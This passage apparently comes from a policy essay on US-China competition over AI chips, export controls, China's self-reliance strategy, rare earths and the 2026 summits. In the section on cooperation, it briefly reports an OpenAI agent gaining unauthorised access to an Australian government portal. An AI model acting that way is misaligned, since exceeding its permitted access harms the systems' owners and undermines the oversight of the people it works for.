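- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- They need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations.
- Companies that design chips have fewer ways to show that a foreign factory may make those chips without a licence. McGuire says this will help to stop Chinese shell companies from using TSMC and Samsung.

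Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 chip has roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that already provided more compute than this to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence.

The administration had reason to worry about 760 H200s in a Malaysian data centre even though it had licensed the direct sale of nearly 580,000. Unlike rental, a licence lets officials decide who gets the chips and how many. Rental also gave Chinese companies access to newer chips that they could not legally buy. The rule might also send some Chinese customers back to licensed purchases, from which the US government takes 25%, but that is unlikely to have been its main purpose because Beijing was holding those purchases down.

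China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". Issuing the rule just before a summit therefore involved some diplomatic risk, as we would expect if the administration now put security first. But the administration also faced a scandal over chip smuggling and expected hostile questions from Congress, so it had domestic reasons to act when it did.

### Huang's resignation and return

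The United States has given up chip sales to slow China's progress in AI, but not consistently. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the restrictions to chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, another chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. That summer the Trump administration reversed course and agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. The early controls suggest that the US put its lead over China above its companies' sales, while the H20 decision suggests that commercial interests can still change the policy.

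The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia the same day (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that diversion occurred.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that it could not control what happened further along the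 supply chain.

Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was away from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to let Nvidia's board speak to administration officials about Huang's return. They also quote a Justice Department official who said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

| Claim | Status on 9 December 2026 |
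|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China | Huang says he believes it |
| Megaspeed helped divert chips to China | A federal indictment alleges it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Nvidia knowingly sold to a company that diverted chips | Senators raised the possibility, and Huang denies it |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials suspect it, without public proof |
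| Lutnick protected Megaspeed to avoid a trade war | Unnamed sources say so, and Commerce denies the reported confrontation with Bessent |

Nobody has said publicly how many chips were diverted. McGuire considers this the most important gap, because the harm to American security depends on the number.

### What Congress may do

In his opening remarks, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, came close to giving security strict priority over profit. He said that "nothing is more important than national security" and that profit would never come before patriotism (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting his company's profits for years at the expense of security, and asked why the government had let him.

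Legislation is a better guide than a senator's remarks at a hearing about smuggling, which carry no risk for the senator. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign that, with White House support, got the Gain AI Act, a chip control measure, removed from the annual defence bill. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had put three chip control measures into its final version of the new defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

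The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. McGuire says it would ban all exports to China of the most advanced class of ASML machines that China can still buy. The Chip Security Act is meant to make smuggling easier to detect.

China was a great power in both years, and the case against selling it chips was much the same, but the scandal was new. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and campaigners said in November that the scandal had made legislation more likely. Rivalry with China explains why bills were already waiting, but a realist would have expected them to pass without a scandal.

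Even the new measures would not end the trade, because the Overwatch Act would still let the government license H200s case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress would draw a line between chips too dangerous to sell and the rest, much as Raimondo did in 2023, but at a far higher level of performance.

### What the controls have cost

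Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and orders in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Huang said in May 2025 that a Chinese market worth $50 billion a year was effectively closed to American companies. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, although by then Beijing had contributed to the fall by discouraging purchases.

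These sums look very different beside an American economy that produces about $30 trillion a year.

| Cost or revenue | Amount | Share of a year's US output |
|---|---|---|
| H20 write-down, 2025 | $4.5 billion | 0.015% |
| Lost H20 sales at $8 billion a quarter | $32 billion a year | 0.11% |
| Huang's estimate of the Chinese market | $50 billion a year | 0.17% |
| Government's 25% of recent China sales, if it applied to all of them | $2.4 billion a year | 0.008% |

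The largest figure is similar to the estimated cost of American export controls in 1985, about 0.2% of output. It overstates the loss because part of every sale pays TSMC to make the chips in Taiwan, and because Nvidia, when it cannot meet demand, can sell many of the chips meant for China to other customers. However, Huang argues that lost sales help Chinese competitors who will later challenge American companies everywhere, and a single year's figures do not include that effect.

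Giving up $50 billion of chip sales is too small a sacrifice to show much about how a government ranks its goals. Suppose officials care only about prosperity and believe a war with China would cost a year of American output, or $30 trillion. They should still refuse the sales if they think the sales would raise the chance of such a war by more than about one in 600. A refusal would be better evidence of the government's priorities if it cost far more, perhaps several per cent of national output.

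The small sums are better evidence of the government's priorities when it loosens its controls. If officials approved H200 sales mainly for the money and knew that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces, they gave up security for a fairly small sum.

### Rare earths instead of profit

American officials may also have allowed the chip sales to keep rare earths coming from China, which can restrict their export. If that explains the concessions, neither Nvidia's profits nor the government's share was decisive.

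Statements by both rival secretaries support this account of the H20. In July 2025 Lutnick said the administration had made the chip part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Bessent said the United States had used the chip in negotiations with China in Geneva and London. Trump approved sales of the H200 less than six weeks after he and Xi agreed a wider trade truce in late October. Fear of breaking that truce would also explain why Commerce stopped adding companies to the Entity List, a decision that brought in no revenue.

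Rare earths explain the H200 sale less well. Beijing showed little interest in the chip, which counts against reading the sale as a favour to it. The American government also bargained hard over its share of the revenue, first asking for half, which suggests that it saw the sale as a source of income. The most likely explanation is that rare earths did much to bring about the H20 reversal and the delay over Megaspeed, while commercial arguments and the wish to keep Chinese companies using American chips had more to do with the H200.

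If rare-earth pressure was decisive, the concessions are weak evidence of whether the US government ranks security above prosperity. Suppose selling H20s would lower American security by two points, while a rare-earth cutoff would cost $200 billion and lower security by five points, because arms manufacturers need the metals. The government should then sell the chips whichever goal it ranks first. The concession would be evidence against a strict priority for security only if the armed forces already had secure supplies and the cutoff threatened civilian industry alone.

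Realists can accept this account, since it treats trade as one more source of power. It gives less support to the view that interdependence eases rivalry. China's control over rare earth supplies restrained American policy, but it also gave American officials a reason to find other suppliers.

### What each explanation predicted

| Explanation | Tightening, 2022–2023 | Loosening, 2025 | Tightening, November 2026 |
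|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive realism | Expected | Unexpected, unless China forced it | Expected, but sooner |
| Defensive realism | Expected for chips that threaten security | Plausible for the H20, harder for the H200 | Expected if diversion was a serious risk |
| Restraint through interdependence | Unexpected | Expected once China threatened supplies | Unexpected just before a summit |
| Company influence | Unexpected | Expected | Unexpected without the scandal |
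| Officials' beliefs and rivalries | Depends on who holds office | Expected after the change of administration | Expected once Bessent's side prevailed |

Offensive realism explains US chip controls best over the whole period. Morrison Foerster describes a clear trend towards wider controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", and the November rule continued that trend under a president who had twice loosened policy. A theory of great-power politics is supposed to explain such trends better than it explains individual decisions.

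The domestic explanations are better at explaining timing. They account for the change after Biden left office, the influence of Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 and the burst of activity after the scandal. But an explanation based on which officials are winning can fit almost any decision after the fact, unless it identifies those officials beforehand.

A weighted priority is compatible with every decision in the table, so it is the safest description, but it also rules out the least. It is more useful when applied to the chips the government would not allow Nvidia to sell. Blackwell chips would have earned Nvidia and the Treasury more than H200s, and Huang had better access to the president than almost any other executive. Yet even at its most permissive, the administration kept Blackwell chips out of China. If company influence alone had set policy, we would expect Nvidia to have been allowed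 to sell its best product in one of its largest potential markets. A White House spokesman told Mollman and Feldman that policy on the most advanced chips had been "very consistent", and the record is consistent with that narrow claim.

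## China's choices between growth and self-reliance

The Chinese government also has to choose between growth and security when its companies want American chips. If it refuses to let them buy the chips, it gives up growth and some power today in the hope of a safer supply later.

### Limits on Nvidia's chips

The Chinese government first discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration said it would license exports of the chip again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors" that outsiders could use. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The authorities then told Chinese technology companies to stop ordering the H20.

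Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending that July. This proves little, because according to Fortune (2025) the US government only began issuing licences that month. The following quarter is better evidence, because sales stayed very low even though some customers had licences.

The H200 is much more powerful, and the Chinese government eventually allowed some imports. In July 2026 officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, put that total at less than half of what the companies had requested.

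Companies could use the chips only for training and had to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model), according to 권's *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

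Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. That revenue was $89 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million. They rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue.

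Nvidia then stopped shipping. Kress did not explain why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of a Reuters report. The Chinese business outlet Caixin, in *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), describes Nvidia's new management as much more cautious about China after Jensen Huang's departure. The halt may have been Nvidia's own decision, so we can't count it as another Chinese refusal.

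### The compute China went without

The research group Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing performance. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 while Nvidia makes 5.9 million, and that Huawei's chips are much weaker.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of the largest data centres in China. They counted its cooling units on satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their best estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the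 largest data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23,000,000 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1,150,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| H200s that Washington licensed for China | nearly 580,000 |
| H200s that Beijing planned to allow | under 200,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |

If Chinese companies asked for more than 400,000 H200s and their government planned to allow fewer than 200,000, the limit left them at least 200,000 short. That shortfall is equivalent to almost a quarter of Huawei's output for the year, or two and a half sites like Horinger. Their loss is smaller if they can run some of the disallowed chips abroad.

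One Chinese report suggests that the country has more compute than these estimates imply. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a site that the AI developer Z.ai has filled entirely with Chinese chips. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt would run about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei will make this year. Cottier and Bye, however, searched widely and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Both accounts could be correct, because Z.ai has switched on only part of its site.

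The financial sacrifice is small. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 200,000 chips would cost $6 billion, or 0.03% of a Chinese economy of roughly $20 trillion. If the chips would have added five times their price to output, the loss would be 0.15% of the economy. The Chinese limits, like the American controls, cost too little to show whether the balance of power has strict or only weighted priority over prosperity.

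China could have given up much more by refusing chips if Washington had offered more of them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese officials' response to an offer of that size would reveal far more about their priorities.

### Security or protection?

The Chinese government might limit Nvidia's sales because it fears dependence on a rival or because it wants to shelter Huawei and other domestic chipmakers from a better competitor.

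China has reason to fear dependence after the American reversals on the H20 and Lutnick's remark about addiction. That fear could also explain the regulator's questions about backdoors, though a government that wanted to help Huawei could have used them as a pretext.

Huawei already has plenty of customers, so it does not need the ones that protection would normally bring. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Its output depends mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Limiting H200 imports does not relieve that shortage, so in 2026 the limits leave China with less compute without adding to Huawei's production.

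China's rule that inference must run on Chinese chips could still help domestic chipmakers later. Chinese AI software is unreliable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. The rule gives thousands of engineers a reason to fix the software and assures investors that new chip factories will have buyers.

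The requirement to keep most H200s abroad is harder to explain as protection against a cutoff. Chips in a Malaysian data centre are just as exposed to American policy, as the November rule on remote access showed. But the requirement keeps American hardware out of data centres in China, which a government worried about backdoors would want, and it leaves the domestic market to Chinese suppliers.

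The two motives also overlap, because a country can stop depending on foreign chips only if its own chipmakers survive and improve. China is still far from ending that dependence. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's leading chip in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. It expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign parts this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's compute output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

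Beijing therefore seems to have both motives, with self-reliance as its general aim. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still focusing on self-sufficiency. That explains why it permitted H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but banned them for inference, where Chinese chips are a better substitute.

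The information available to officials also changed. In August 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that domestic companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs. Officials who believed this would have expected to lose little by refusing the H20. By July 2026 companies had asked for several hundred thousand H200s, so officials must have known that compute was short. Their decision to allow some imports but keep the limit is the clearest sign that the Chinese government has knowingly given up some growth for self-reliance.

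### Refusal and the race

The limits are also evidence about whether China is racing to superintelligence. Suppose that buying freely would give China 10 units of new compute a year. If it refuses, it gets 7 a year for three years and then 12 a year, because its own industry has grown faster. After three years, it would have 21 units instead of 30, and it would need another four and a half years to make up the difference.

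| Years from now | Total if China buys | Total if China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 21 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 |
| 7.5 | 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 105 |

With these invented figures, a government that expected the contest to end within seven years should buy every chip it can. A government that expected a longer rivalry, or an American embargo in the meantime, would have reason not to buy them. Chinese policy looks more like preparation for a long rivalry. An offensive realist can accept this, since a state can pursue power patiently, but it counts against the narrower claim that China is driven by fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage within a few years.

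Officials might instead believe that smuggled chips, rented foreign compute and better algorithms will keep Chinese companies close enough to the frontier. In that case they could refuse H200s and still be competing to build advanced AI.

### AI Plus and the case for diffusion

China's main AI policy promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for adoption of applications such as AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. The guidelines set no date for building AGI or superintelligence.

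The adoption targets are less demanding than they sound. The guidelines do not specify how officials should measure adoption, and if a phone with an AI assistant counts as a smart device, a large share of the population may already qualify. The targets still show local governments and state companies what Beijing wants from them.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping similarly called for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications, and told officials to concentrate resources on advanced chips and basic software, according to the official account. If diffusion makes a country powerful, as Ding argues, these aims are compatible. Factories that use AI add to growth now and to national power later, and domestic chips prevent a rival from shutting those factories down.

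In August 2025, Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the researcher Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley had become fixated on AGI while China concentrated on applying existing AI.

Chinese companies also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and this supports the diffusion view. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count two recent ones, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, as evidence that China is at the frontier. An American company or military contractor can download such a model as easily as a Chinese factory can. A government that expected the best model to decide the balance of power would have good reason to stop such releases.

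Open releases also have commercial advantages. A company that is slightly behind can win users by giving its model away, and free models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. So the releases may show only that Chinese officials do not think today's models are dangerous to share, and they could change their minds about a later model.

### Evidence that China pursues the frontier

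In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should pay attention to developing AGI, encourage innovation and guard against the risks. The following month, the Beijing city government published measures to promote AGI. Neither text defines AGI in detail or treats it as a weapon that would let one state dominate the others.

The companies are more explicit about their goals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Such ambitions attract researchers and investors, but the companies have also spent heavily on them.

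Several Chinese companies are trying to build frontier AI models without American hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines leaked remarks about Huawei's systems by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If Meituan's claim is accurate, Chinese chips can already support very large training projects, though they may still be slower or more expensive to use than Nvidia's.

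The projects will need to become much larger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 chips, and that experts estimate a leading model could require millions by 2030. Horinger is big enough to train GPT-4 but far too small for a model that needs millions of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Some Chinese technology leaders have lowered their expectations, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

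Public money is going into both compute and chips. The state's third chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, nearly six times as much as the national AI fund that followed it. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports a draft plan to build a national data center network by 2028 with 80% domestic chips. The network could run AI services for the whole economy, and it could also train frontier models if the government connected enough of the chips and reserved them for training.

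The 80% rule would slow the plan down. If half of the $295 billion pays for chips and 80% of that goes to Chinese ones, it would buy 5.9 million Chinese chips at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's best model. That is about four years of Huawei's present production. A government that put speed first would fill its data centres with whatever chips it could import. According to Everlyn and colleagues, China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity compared with 56 in the United States, so it is much further behind in chips than in buildings and electricity.

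The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are racing to build better models while their government gives more weight to adoption and domestic supply. The government does not act as though a few months' lead in AI would decide China's survival. It helps the companies by allocating H200s for training, but holds them back by limiting the total number of these chips.

### Rare earths

China's own export controls show what its government will give up to put pressure on a rival. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the Commerce Ministry and the customs administration began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. Manufacturers use these magnets in cars, wind turbines, missiles and fighter aircraft.

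In October 2025 the ministry went much further with Announcement No. 61, which required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence for certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the products' value. Officials would generally refuse exports to foreign militaries, and would review applications case by case if the materials were for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The ministry exempted humanitarian supplies, such as those for medical emergencies, and insisted that the controls were not a ban.

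This design resembles the American chip controls. It targets the rival's military and most advanced industries, allows ordinary trade, and applies Chinese law to companies in other countries. It fits Farrell and Newman's concept of a chokepoint.

In November 2025, the ministry suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licensing system. The suspension was part of a truce in which the United States suspended some of its export restrictions. Chinese officials therefore gave up some of their ability to hold back American arms production in return for better access to technology and trade. A government that put security strictly first could make that bargain if it thought the American restrictions were the greater danger. But the speed of the exchange suggests that the October rules were largely a bargaining tool.

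Restricting rare-earth exports also costs China little at first. Its exports of the metals and magnets bring in only a few billion dollars a year, while a shortage can stop foreign car factories whose output is worth far more. China stands to lose more later, when customers look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

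### The draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes exemptions that would protect much of the trade. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on servers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

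The exemption for online access makes sense for a government that cares about relative gains. When a foreign customer pays to use a model running in China, the Chinese company earns money and keeps its know-how. If the company installs the model abroad, someone might copy it.

The draft is more lenient towards open-weight models. It exempts technology that companies have already made public through open releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. A government concerned only with relative power would restrict open-weight models more tightly, since rivals can download the whole model for free. The leniency fits a policy of spreading Chinese AI around the world, or the government may simply recognise that nobody can recall a model after its release.

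Officials could still use the licensing system to stop future releases. If a Chinese company built a model as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, they could refuse to let the company publish the weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the rules are still a draft, and exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect. We will learn more from how the ministry treats the first dangerous model than from the draft's wording.

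### What outsiders cannot see

We have no account of China's decisions comparable to those of the American chip dispute, which include leaked arguments between named cabinet secretaries, congressional testimony and company filings. Most of what we know about the H200 limits comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists, and the Chinese government has not published the rules it gave to companies. Official texts show what leaders want their subordinates to do, but not what the leaders fear.

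At least three pieces of evidence would help a great deal: a record of whether China's leaders expect superintelligence and how soon, evidence of any secret military or state project to build it, and data on how Chinese organisations use their compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know the last of these unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

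American policy may depend on these gaps. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American officials race when they put the chance of a Chinese project at 20%, but would hold back if it were below 10%. Suppose China would be 20% likely to limit H200 imports as it has if it were racing, and 70% likely if it were focused on diffusion. Officials who took the limits into account should then lower their estimate of the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to about 7%, and hold back. If they thought China was just as likely to impose the limits when racing, their estimate would stay at 20% and they would race.

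Mearsheimer would distrust any such estimate of intentions. A national network built to run chatbots and factory software could later train a military system. Capabilities are easier to judge than intentions, because analysts can find large data centres in satellite images and estimate how many chips Huawei makes. Horinger has only about an eighth of the compute at Colossus 2, even at the upper end of Cottier and Bye's range.

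Capabilities are a less reliable guide if a better algorithm could make up for scarce chips, or if Chinese spies could steal an American model. Realists who plan for the worst will give those possibilities great weight, but those who weigh probabilities can be somewhat reassured by China's shortage of compute for as long as it lasts. This second group would have more reason to worry if Beijing began buying every available chip, gathered them at a few secret sites and stopped its companies from releasing their best models.

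## Evidence from US-China talks, safety rules and public spending

If the American and Chinese governments believe they are in a race for survival, we would expect them, beyond the chip trade, to refuse binding limits on AI, because a limit might hurt one side more than the other. We would also expect them to resist safety rules that slow their own companies, and to fund or direct the most important work themselves instead of leaving it to investors. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on all three predictions, mostly about the United States.

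### What the governments agreed in September

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Trump did not expect the summit to produce any guardrails on AI, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that officials had just held the two governments' first dialogue on AI under his administration.

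Each government then published its own account of the results. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
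| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | They agreed to establish one | The same |

The wording is so similar that officials probably negotiated it together. The main difference is what each side calls the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name is no evidence that either leader expects superintelligence in the usual, stricter sense.

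The two governments committed to meeting again and setting up a channel. They did not define an "incident", and Berkowitz notes it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither text limits what either country may build. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will finish negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The governments were more specific about trade. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that the two sides kept working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods. Most of those goods, such as farm products and holiday decorations, are not sensitive. The governments were evidently willing to trade more where neither would gain much military advantage.

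### What the leaders said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention guardrails or report that Trump accepted Xi's proposal. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

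Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would apply to a drone choosing its next target, while the second would let the drone choose for itself as long as a person had ordered the operation.

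We cannot tell which version the leaders meant, because neither government has published the agreement. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement.

| Result | Who reports it | How firm it is | What it limits |
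|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, in writing | Commitment to meet | Nothing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Commitment to set one up | Nothing |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Statement of intent | Nothing yet |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Reported principle without a published text | Military use, but not development |
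| AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account | Xi's proposal | Nothing yet |

The first prediction has held so far, since neither government has accepted a binding limit on developing AI. In AEI's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026), the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands dismisses the Shenzhen meeting altogether because he thinks competition between the great powers is now unrelenting. His dismissal goes too far if it implies that the talks achieved nothing, since even a simple communication channel could help in a crisis.

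### Why rivals cooperate when it is cheap

Realists accept that rivals can cooperate. Mearsheimer writes in *Tragedy* that great powers often cooperate, but that fear of cheating and concern for relative gains limit how far they go. Cooperation is easiest when both sides face the same danger and neither gains an advantage over the other by reducing it.

AI incidents are a good example. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If a similar agent broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. A call from Washington could make both countries safer by preventing retaliation.

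Grieco's formula shows why such a channel is easier to accept than a limit on AI. Suppose the channel benefits each country by 5. Their gains are equal, so both governments value it at 5, however much they care about relative gains. Now suppose a cap on training compute would also bring each country 5 in added safety. The United States would lose 4 from the cap, because American companies have more compute to give up, and China would lose only 1. The net gains are 1 for the United States and 4 for China, a gap of 3, so the American government refuses if k, its sensitivity to the gap, is above one third.

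Each government has treated proposals to slow down AI development as something that would help its rival. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of spreading fear to benefit the United States. These remarks are better evidence of concern for relative gains than the lack of a treaty is, though politicians may also use a foreign rival as an excuse to reject rules they dislike for other reasons.

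The lack of a treaty is weak evidence, because rival theories predict it too. A government that cared only about prosperity would not want to limit a profitable industry. A government that put survival first would see no reason for a limit if it did not believe AI could escape human control. Even a government that believed in this danger might refuse to stop alone, as in the models of mutual restraint described earlier.

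It is also early in the US-China talks. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree on numerical limits for missile launchers until 1972. By then each could count the other's launchers from satellites. Both feared falling behind, so such fear does not rule out binding limits when each side can check the other's compliance. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the US and Chinese governments should get used to talking before an emergency. Such talks might eventually lead to an agreement on inspections.

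The Trump administration wants to limit how far the talks go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to keep their lead. His position fits the realist expectation that rival states will cooperate where they give up little and keep competing elsewhere, particularly since his government had tightened its controls on chips three days before the Shenzhen summit.

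### The Action Plan and American safety rules

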